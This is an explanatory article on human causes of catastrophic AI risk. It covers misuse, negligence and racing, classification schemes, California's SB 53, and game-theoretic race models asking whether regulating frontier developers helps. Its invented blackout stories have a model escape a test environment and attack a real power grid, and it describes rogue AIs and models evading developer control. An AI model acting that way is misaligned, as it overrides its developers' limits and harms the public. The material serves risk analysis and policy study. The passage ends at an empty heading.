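# Human choices as causes of catastrophic AI risk, and whether regulating developers addresses them

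## What counts as a human cause of an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm ranging from mass death or billions of dollars in damage to human extinction. It can begin with a person's decision, as when an attacker uses a system to do harm, a company runs a dangerous test carelessly, or a competitor drops a precaution to stay ahead. Researchers have been classifying these human causes for about a decade, and legislators have begun writing laws with some of them in mind. Many of the proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (several laws define them by the computing power they use in training). People disagree about whether regulating and monitoring those companies would make the dangerous decisions rarer.

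### One blackout, three stories

Here are three invented stories with the same ending. In January, malicious software shuts down a cold region's power grid for nine days, and 300 people die.

In one story, a man with a grudge against the electricity company asks a commercial AI model to write the software, then runs it himself. This is deliberate misuse, in which a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. How much the model mattered depends on its uplift, which is how much more it helped him do the harmful task than other sources would have.

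In another story, nobody wants a blackout. An AI company builds a dummy power grid to test how well its new model can break into computers. The engineer in charge doesn't check whether the test machines can reach the internet. They can, and the model attacks the real grid. The company has been negligent, even though the engineer never noticed the risk. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk, and a reasonable person running a hacking test would check the connection.

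In a variation of this case, the engineer does check, finds the connection open and tells the managers that closing it will take a week. A rival plans to release its own model in four days, so the managers run the test anyway. They are reckless because they go ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. They are also under competitive pressure, meaning incentives that push people to take risks none of them would choose alone. The rival's managers may well be skipping safety measures for the same reason. Researchers have built formal models of races like this.

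Both company stories also involve misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. The company meant the model to attack the dummy grid, but it attacked the real one, so the blackout has both a human cause and a machine cause. In the story of the man with a grudge, the company may also have contributed. Suppose it once had a filter that would have refused his request, but switched it off, knowing the danger, because it annoyed paying customers. Then the blackout might not have happened without both his misuse and the company's recklessness.

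Real events also have intertwined causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. Calling the crash a "software failure" or an "engineer's error" would be partly right but would leave out why the engineers turned off the brake.

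### Ways of sorting the causes

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify how an AI system becomes dangerous. He sorted the pathways by timing, before or after deployment (the system's release into use), and by four causes. People can make a system dangerous on purpose, for instance by building robot soldiers, or by hacking a medical system and reversing its goal so that it maximizes cancer cases. They can also do so by mistake, through bugs, goals that don't match human values, or a thoughtless command. The environment can make a system dangerous, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware. Finally, a system can become dangerous independently, by improving itself until it pursues goals of its own. The two timings and four causes form a table of eight cells, and Yampolskiy conceded that most problems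 would fit in more than one.

His main claim was that malice deserves more attention than error. A malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault, so an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. This seems right as an argument about the worst case. But it includes no estimate of how many people both want to build such an AI and could, so it can't establish that malice accounts for most of the risk. The table is also too coarse to separate different failures within companies, since it puts both the engineer who forgot to check and the managers who knew and went ahead under "by mistake".

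By 2019 many analysts had settled on a simpler division into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories describe only the last step in what is often a long chain of causes. This leads policymakers to focus on that step, with measures such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology and people's incentives shape each other. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped to bring about a war that few had sought, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

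Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines reducing the risk by changing a malicious person's motive or removing their access to the tool, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations neither change would reduce the risk much. For example, if the managers who ran the hacking test were fired, their successors would face the same rival and have the same four days.

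This can be pushed too far, since one stubborn manager could have stopped that particular test. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a much graver case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, was aboard and talked the captain out of it. His choice mattered enormously, but Hendrycks and colleagues attribute his presence on that submarine to luck, and such luck is poor protection over hundreds of tests at several companies.

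In their own overview, Hendrycks and colleagues name four sources of catastrophic risk, each with a type of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These causes closely match Yampolskiy's four columns, except that "environment" now means competition between companies and nations rather than cosmic rays and signals from space. The overview adds more detail about what goes wrong inside a company, such as managers suppressing internal concerns, underinvesting in safety research or failing to prevent theft of the model. It also adds that when many groups hold the same dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills, hoping to save lives, and thereby gives it to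 someone who wants a weapon. They class this as recklessness and consider it potentially as dangerous as malice.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by accountability. They borrow the fault tree method from safety engineering, in which each branch is a question whose possible answers cover every case. Their questions are whose actions led to the risk, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. They argue that Yampolskiy's table doesn't cover every case because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention, which may not exist when many systems from many companies are involved. They call this type of risk "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

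Their type "willful indifference" fits the managers in the third blackout story. Staff detect a risk, but the company is profiting from its present course and is unlikely to change without some chance of exposure or outside intervention. Of the four classifications, this classification comes closest to separating recklessness from honest error.

The table below places the three blackout stories in each scheme. The placements are interpretations, and some are arguable.

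| | The man with a grudge | The engineer who did not check | The managers who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | By mistake, before deployment | By mistake, before deployment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure, with an accident as the last step |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risk | AI race and organizational risk |
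| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization | Impact bigger than expected | Willful indifference |

Everyone agrees on how to classify the man with a grudge, but the managers are harder to classify, and the label affects the remedy. Calling the cause a "mistake" suggests better engineering, while calling it "structure" suggests a rule that binds both companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents a newer scheme that tries to avoid a single label. It describes each of six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and entity (who or what acts). It then traces the steps from the initial hazard to the harm, which is useful for policy because a rule can break the chain at any step.

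### How often published lists name a human cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that gathers risks from other people's lists. Its fourth edition appeared in December 2025, according to the project's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that the database holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and that 1,480 of those risks had enough information to code by cause. The coders marked a risk as human if a person's decision or action causes it, as AI if a system's decision or action does, and as "other" if it arises from the interaction of the two or the source is unclear. They marked 42% as AI, 38% as human and 21% as other (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%, and the remaining risks had no clear intent.

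These shares count mentions rather than measure probability. If ten documents warn about fraud and one warns about an engineered pandemic, fraud gets ten times as many entries, however dangerous either one is. The database covers plagiarism as well as mass death, and Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The shares also depend on which documents are included. Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported shares of 51% for AI and 34% for humans in the first edition, in August 2024. The gap then shrank from 17 points to 4 as the collection grew from 43 documents to 74, which is not evidence that people had become more dangerous.

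The coding also tends to follow the last step in the chain, a habit Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained about. In both company stories the model attacks the grid, so a coder might well write "AI", although an engineer's or a manager's choice made the attack possible. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many "AI risks" call for human intervention in design, development or governance. The code for intent has a similar gap. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The managers knew a blackout was possible but hoped it wouldn't happen, so their recklessness would presumably be coded "unintentional", as an undetected bug would be.

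This matters once regulators use the codes. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks coded as human-caused through training requirements and those coded as AI-caused through technical standards. Training might have helped the engineer who forgot to check, but it would not have helped the managers, who already knew what a course would have taught them.

About 62% of the risks coded in the repository arise after deployment and only 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues observe that human-caused risks before deployment get minimal attention in the research. Both company stories take place at that stage.

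### Where a rule can act, and with what

A law can intervene at several points between the production of chips and the blackout. The earliest is the supplier of chips or rented computing power. Frontier models need so much computing power that a supplier can tell roughly who is able to train one. Critch and Russell cite a proposal along these lines from Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organization RAND. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that companies should have to report computing clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips, along with very large training runs and models. But a supplier can't see what a developer does in its tests or what a customer with a grudge types into a finished model.

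The developer decides which tests to run, which safeguards to install and when to release. Both company stories depend on these choices, and so does the filter that might have stopped the attacker. The large exception to the developer's control is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter it. For these models, a rule on the developer has to apply before publication, because afterwards the developer can't switch the model off or watch who uses it.

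The business customer, a company that builds its own product on the developer's model, comes next in the chain. It can check who its clients are and limit which machines the product can access. The user comes last, and ordinary criminal law already covers him if he sabotages a power grid.

Lawmakers have five main instruments:

- Disclosure is a duty to tell the public or an official body about risks, precautions and incidents.
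- An audit is a check of a developer's conduct, in its strongest form by an outside body (a third-party audit).
- Licensing forbids anyone to train, use or release a model without official approval.
- A stop order is an official order to halt the training, use or release of a model.
- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee, and so can see more than a visiting auditor. The law may also set a safety floor, the minimum precautions developers must take before any harm occurs. Without one, an auditor can check only whether a company kept its own promises, however weak.

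### California's threshold for a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, shows that the model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model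 with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier analysis for a California Assembly committee describes a draft of the bill with a threshold of 100 people. Both figures are far below extinction. The cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A similar attack with expert-level help from a frontier model would easily pass the threshold.

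Whether an incident meets California's definition depends as much on its kind as on its size. The blackout kills 300 people in all three stories. The company stories probably meet the definition, because the model carries out a cyberattack that nobody directed. The story of the man with a grudge seems to fall outside it, because he asked for computer code, which is not on the act's list of weapons, and ran the attack himself. The act also excludes information already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, which is the idea of uplift in legal language.

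### Four questions for any rule

A duty on developers does not always directly reach the person who makes the choice. It reaches the managers who approved the test, but it reaches the man with a grudge only through whatever safeguards the developer then installs. If he is using an altered copy of an open-weight model, it may not reach him at all.

A rule can also influence a person's choice by changing what they gain from it. The managers wanted to keep up with a rival, so a fine smaller than the value of the lost week to the company would not change their decision. A rule that makes the rival wait too would remove most of their reason to hurry. Such incentives don't work on everyone. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, and the threat of damages would not have deterred its members. A rule meant to stop people like that has to limit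 what they can get hold of.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a working norm requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Even a willing auditor may lack the technical means. In a story by Critch and Russell, a company's automated system harms its users while expanding the company's business. A worried employee brings in an outside auditor, but nobody can work out how the system reaches its decisions, so the auditor finds no fault and the harm continues.

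One test of regulation is whether it acts in time. Liability pays out after the harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make managers more careful beforehand. This deterrent weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Timing matters for smaller disasters too. In both company stories, the model attacked the grid while its developer was still testing it, so a safety check that the law requires only at release would have come too late.

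## Why competing developers cut safety, in formal models

In the last of the blackout stories, managers ran a test they knew to be dangerous because a rival was four days from releasing its own model. Economists and game theorists have modelled races like this to find out when dropping a precaution is a developer's best choice, and whether a rule would change that. The models cover recklessness under competitive pressure, but not cases like the man with a grudge. They can show whether an argument is consistent, but not how likely a catastrophe is, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

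### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that researchers were still citing in 2026. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

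A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to it if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7, so a rival that accepts defeat has an expected payoff of 0.35. The rival could instead cut its own safety to just under 0.5, which makes up the capability gap, and win the race with an expected payoff of almost 0.5. The rival therefore does better by undercutting, which gives the leader a reason to lower its own safety below 0.7.

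In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the rival gets s(1 − e) by accepting defeat and about s − Δ by undercutting. Undercutting is better for the rival when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without being undercut, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This matches the formula in the paper, which explains it in words but doesn't show the algebra. In the example, the limit is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

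The rival never wins this race, but the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4 to keep the rival from undercutting it, which leaves both teams worse off. If the leader could take full precautions and still win, its payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the rival's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader took full precautions, the rival would do better still by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.8 and winning.

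### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety, and the lower the risk. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 2.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
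|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk here, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. The top team's average lead over the runner-up is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

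Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut safety sharply, while a team without that information can only respond to the average case. This complicates the case for disclosure, but the finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, so a rule that made developers publish their precautions but not their progress would not have the same effect.

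### Adding a safety floor

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no regulator, so this reference adds one in the extension below. The extension keeps the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and it assumes that inspectors can perfectly measure safety and enforce a minimum level.

Suppose the law requires both teams to take precautions of at least 0.6. The rival can no longer go lower, so the leader can use its lead of 0.2 to take precautions of about 0.8 and still win. The risk falls from 60% to about 20%. Both teams' payoffs also rise, the leader's from 0.4 to 0.8 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.4.

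If the law sets a safety floor of 0.5 for the leader alone, the leader can't drop to 0.4, the level at which the rival would have given up. The rival then cuts its safety to just under 0.3 and wins, because winning at that level is worth almost 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.25. The risk is then about 70%, higher than with no law.

A stricter safety floor on the leader alone works better. If the leader must keep its safety level at 0.9 or higher, the rival can win with a level of about 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. In this example, such a floor raises the risk if it is between 0.4 and 0.6 and lowers it if it is higher. This benefit depends on the rival caring whether its own AI works. The leader also loses the race, which gives it a strong reason to oppose the law.

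| Floor | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 for both | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 for both | Leader | About 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 for the leader alone | Rival | About 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 for the leader alone | Rival | About 0.7 | 30% |

A common floor can also be too low to matter. Without any law, the rival can credibly threaten to undercut only down to 0.2, so a floor of 0.1 would have no effect. The law most needs to cover the team in second place. A floor of 0.6 for the rival alone would work as well as a floor for both, because the leader would choose 0.8 anyway. A law that covers only the most famous developer, and not, for instance, a foreign competitor close behind, therefore constrains the wrong team.

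### When sanctions help and when they only slow things down

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move. It models which strategies would spread among 100 virtual developers racing in pairs. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

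In each round, two developers share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays 1 for precautions. An unsafe one moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. A developer therefore earns more in that round by being unsafe, whatever its opponent does.

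The first developer to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that tie share it. An unsafe developer is deterred only by the chance of being caught and the chance of a setback that wipes out all its winnings. A developer that is never safe suffers this setback with probability p.

When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the market, and two thresholds determine the outcome. If all developers are unsafe, they finish v times as fast as if all were safe, but they lose their winnings with probability p. Their average earnings are then v(1 − p) times as high, so they would do better if all were safe when p > 1 − 1/v.

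Safe behavior spreads by copying only if it earns more than unsafe behavior against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, for a total of 3/2, which is then multiplied by v(1 − p). Safety therefore spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

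At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk of a setback is enough to make developers act safely without a law. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they all acted safely, but unsafe behavior spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and in a short race it is the only range where they think regulation is needed. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by hurrying, so a safety rule only slows innovation. In a long race, where everyday income matters more than a distant prize, developers can be more careful than is good for them, and weaker monitoring would raise their average payoff.

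Opponents of regulation can fairly cite these results for ordinary products. The results are much weaker for catastrophes, because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a setback hurts the other racers, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same, but that version still leaves out bystanders, such as the 300 people who die in the blackout. If the model counted harm to bystanders and that harm were large enough, a 5% risk could justify a rule.

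The model also bears on whether customers and reputation could replace a regulator. An unsafe developer may be found out in any round, and it then earns nothing because nobody uses its product. This threat restrains developers well in a long race but barely matters in a short one, because the prize is too large. The short-race results stay the same even if a developer that is found out loses its market income in every later round. A fine on ordinary sales would presumably fail for the same reason, but a stop order would not, since it takes away the speed that wins the prize.

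A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models penalties of that kind. Safe developers can slow down an unsafe opponent, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but doing so also slows them down. If the punishment is severe enough to bring both to a halt, and the prize is large, safe developers who punish have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. Outside that zone, punishment can suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoided this problem in several scenarios. Because the punishers in the model are competitors, the result applies only loosely to a government, which doesn't fall behind in the race when it issues an order.

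### Races without a single winner

Both models so far give the prize to whoever finishes first, but real developers can lose the lead and keep earning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits throughout. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its competitor's. Each can race, pause or go at any speed in between. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

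When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and selfish firms can keep to the pace of safety research without government intervention. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement or a rule might help there just by changing those expectations. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can race.

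This is the best theoretical case against assuming that competition must end badly. But it has the same gap as the 2019 model. The firms respond to the danger to their own profits, and a risk too small to worry shareholders may still be far too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about losses to society would find restraint easier.

Repeated choices also reverse the finding about knowledge of rivals. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes. Firms that choose repeatedly can see cheating and respond to it. Frontier developers make repeated choices, so the later model is the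 better guide to the effects of disclosure, although it covers only two firms.

Most other recent models reach more pessimistic conclusions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work). The more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

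Not every remedy in this model involves tighter control. If one firm credibly commits to going slowly, the others slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because extra resources let each firm spend more on safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss companies that ask to be regulated. A common rule can raise the companies' own expected payoffs, as the floor of 0.6 did for both teams in the example.

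Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating programming for machine learning to outdoing human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

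The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs race that fast. The model therefore can't be evidence that real labs race because of the prize, but it does show that the prize would have to be a strong motive to explain such speed. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total danger over the takeoff) by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others would explain turning down that month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the difference.

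Gan's model also exposes a weakness in the safety-floor example. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that takes more precautions automatically goes slower, so a safety floor also limits speed. Gan's model treats safety and speed separately. In it, forcing every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs still race. For the same reason, Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits. A lab that slows down alone also achieves little, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

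### If safety costs less speed

In all these models, caution takes a developer time or resources, but in practice it sometimes takes very little. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes minutes, and an AI model that attacks a real power grid would probably delay its developer by far more than the week the managers saved. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour, once detected, might delay the finish, which their model leaves out.

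A small change to the two-team example, again not in the original paper, shows how much the risk depends on how far precautions slow a team down. Suppose they slow it only half as much, so that the score is c − s/2. To make up a lead of 0.2, the rival must now cut its safety by 0.4 instead of 0.2. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%, the same improvement as from a floor of 0.6 for both teams. If precautions didn't slow the teams at all, both would take all of them. Research that reduces the delay from precautions, or customers who pay more for safety, could in principle do as much as a law. But some precautions, such as postponing a release for months, would still cause long delays, and developers in a race would cut those.

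*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* also simplifies the race to AGI to a contest between two identical players, roughly the United States and China, and assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate regardless of how much they spend on it. The paper acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be racing, and that players could choose how much to invest in safety.

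### People playing the race game

There is little evidence from human players. Earlier experiments on contests found that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, although the results vary with the details. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people, recruited online, play an AI race in pairs.

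Each round used the payoffs from the 2019 model. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 units but might then lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round game against a safe opponent, a player who was always unsafe could expect about 109 units in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only about 12 in the group with a maximum of 90%. Two safe players would get 59 each. People in all three groups still often chose the unsafe option.

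Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, seem to have been the least safe, though one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but the link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs. The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices in one version of the analysis, and only when both players had just chosen safe.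 In a simpler version, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because everyone in it had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han leave tests of monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future work, so there is still no good experiment on whether a safety floor or an inspector changes how people race. Language models can't substitute for human players in such experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models followed no common strategy, and some changed their moves when the researchers changed only the format of the answers.

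## Arguments for and against regulating developers

The case for regulating developers starts with harm to other people, which the racing models mostly leave out. None of the 300 people who die in the blackout chose the test or the release date, and the company has a financial reason to consider them only if a court might make it pay. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares AI risk with the climate damage from fossil fuels and the birth defects from the drug thalidomide. In both cases, he argues, companies profited by ignoring harm to other people.

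### What a company can lose

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. Other people bear the rest, which is at least $90 billion.

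Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $50 billion in expected harm but save the company at most $5 billion. If it cost $20 billion, society would want the company to take it, but the shareholders would not. The company has even less incentive to make a disaster smaller. A precaution that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the company nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point in *Your AI Breaks It?* about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, additional deaths no longer affect the company's finances.

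This example leaves out some reasons a company has to be careful. Its managers don't want to die in a catastrophe either, and the prospect of losing $1 trillion is already a strong motive. The example also leaves out benefits to outsiders. A model that helps find a cancer drug may be worth far more to patients than its developer earns from it, so a company that ignores outsiders may also do too little useful work. The example shows why a company would skip certain worthwhile precautions, but not whether the model should exist.

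### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

As the example of the $1 trillion company shows, a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. There may also be no lawsuit at all. If an attacker used several models to design a disease, investigators might never learn which one gave the crucial help. Rules usually cost more than lawsuits, because careful companies have to follow them too, while lawsuits mostly arise after harm. That matters less for frontier AI, because inspectors would have few companies to visit. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025),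 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US companies at the frontier at five to ten.

The best argument for relying on lawsuits is that the people who build a model generally know more about it than officials do, and a badly informed official may demand useless precautions. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that the risks from frontier models are very much real but that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

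*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the precautions and makes claims that an outsider could prove false. The government would set the acceptable level of risk and hire experts to check the argument. Officials can't rely on their own tests alone, because current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. Safety cases use the developer's knowledge, but the government still needs someone who can recognize a bad one.

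Bengio and colleagues also want developers to report incidents and to give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. They want legal protection for whistleblowers, so that the engineer who found the open connection in the third blackout story could have gone to a regulator after the managers ignored him. Bengio and colleagues would focus this scrutiny on the few systems that need billion-dollar supercomputers to train, and leave small models and low-risk academic research largely alone.

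### When the user chooses the harm

Many critics first argue that a rule on developers restrains someone other than the person who chooses to do harm, such as a man with a grudge who decides to black out a region. Forbes' *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* criticizes the debate for concentrating on "Terminator scenarios" and neglecting bad actors.

A related objection is that safety depends on context. The owner of a power grid could test its defenses with the same code an attacker would use, and no one can tell from the code who plans to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this, even though they favor regulating developers. They imagine a company that owns a capable AI agent with no dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has such data. The two together could be far more dangerous than either alone, and testing each model separately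 would miss that danger.

But lawmakers can go after the user and also put duties on the developer. One filter can block thousands of attackers, while the police have to find them one at a time. Neither company story involves a malicious user. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research that developers tend to be able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. Customers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous, or as the developer knows more than they do. The point about context is a good reason not to certify a model as permanently safe. It is also a reason to make the developer keep monitoring how people use the model, and only a rule on developers can require that.

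### Attackers who go elsewhere

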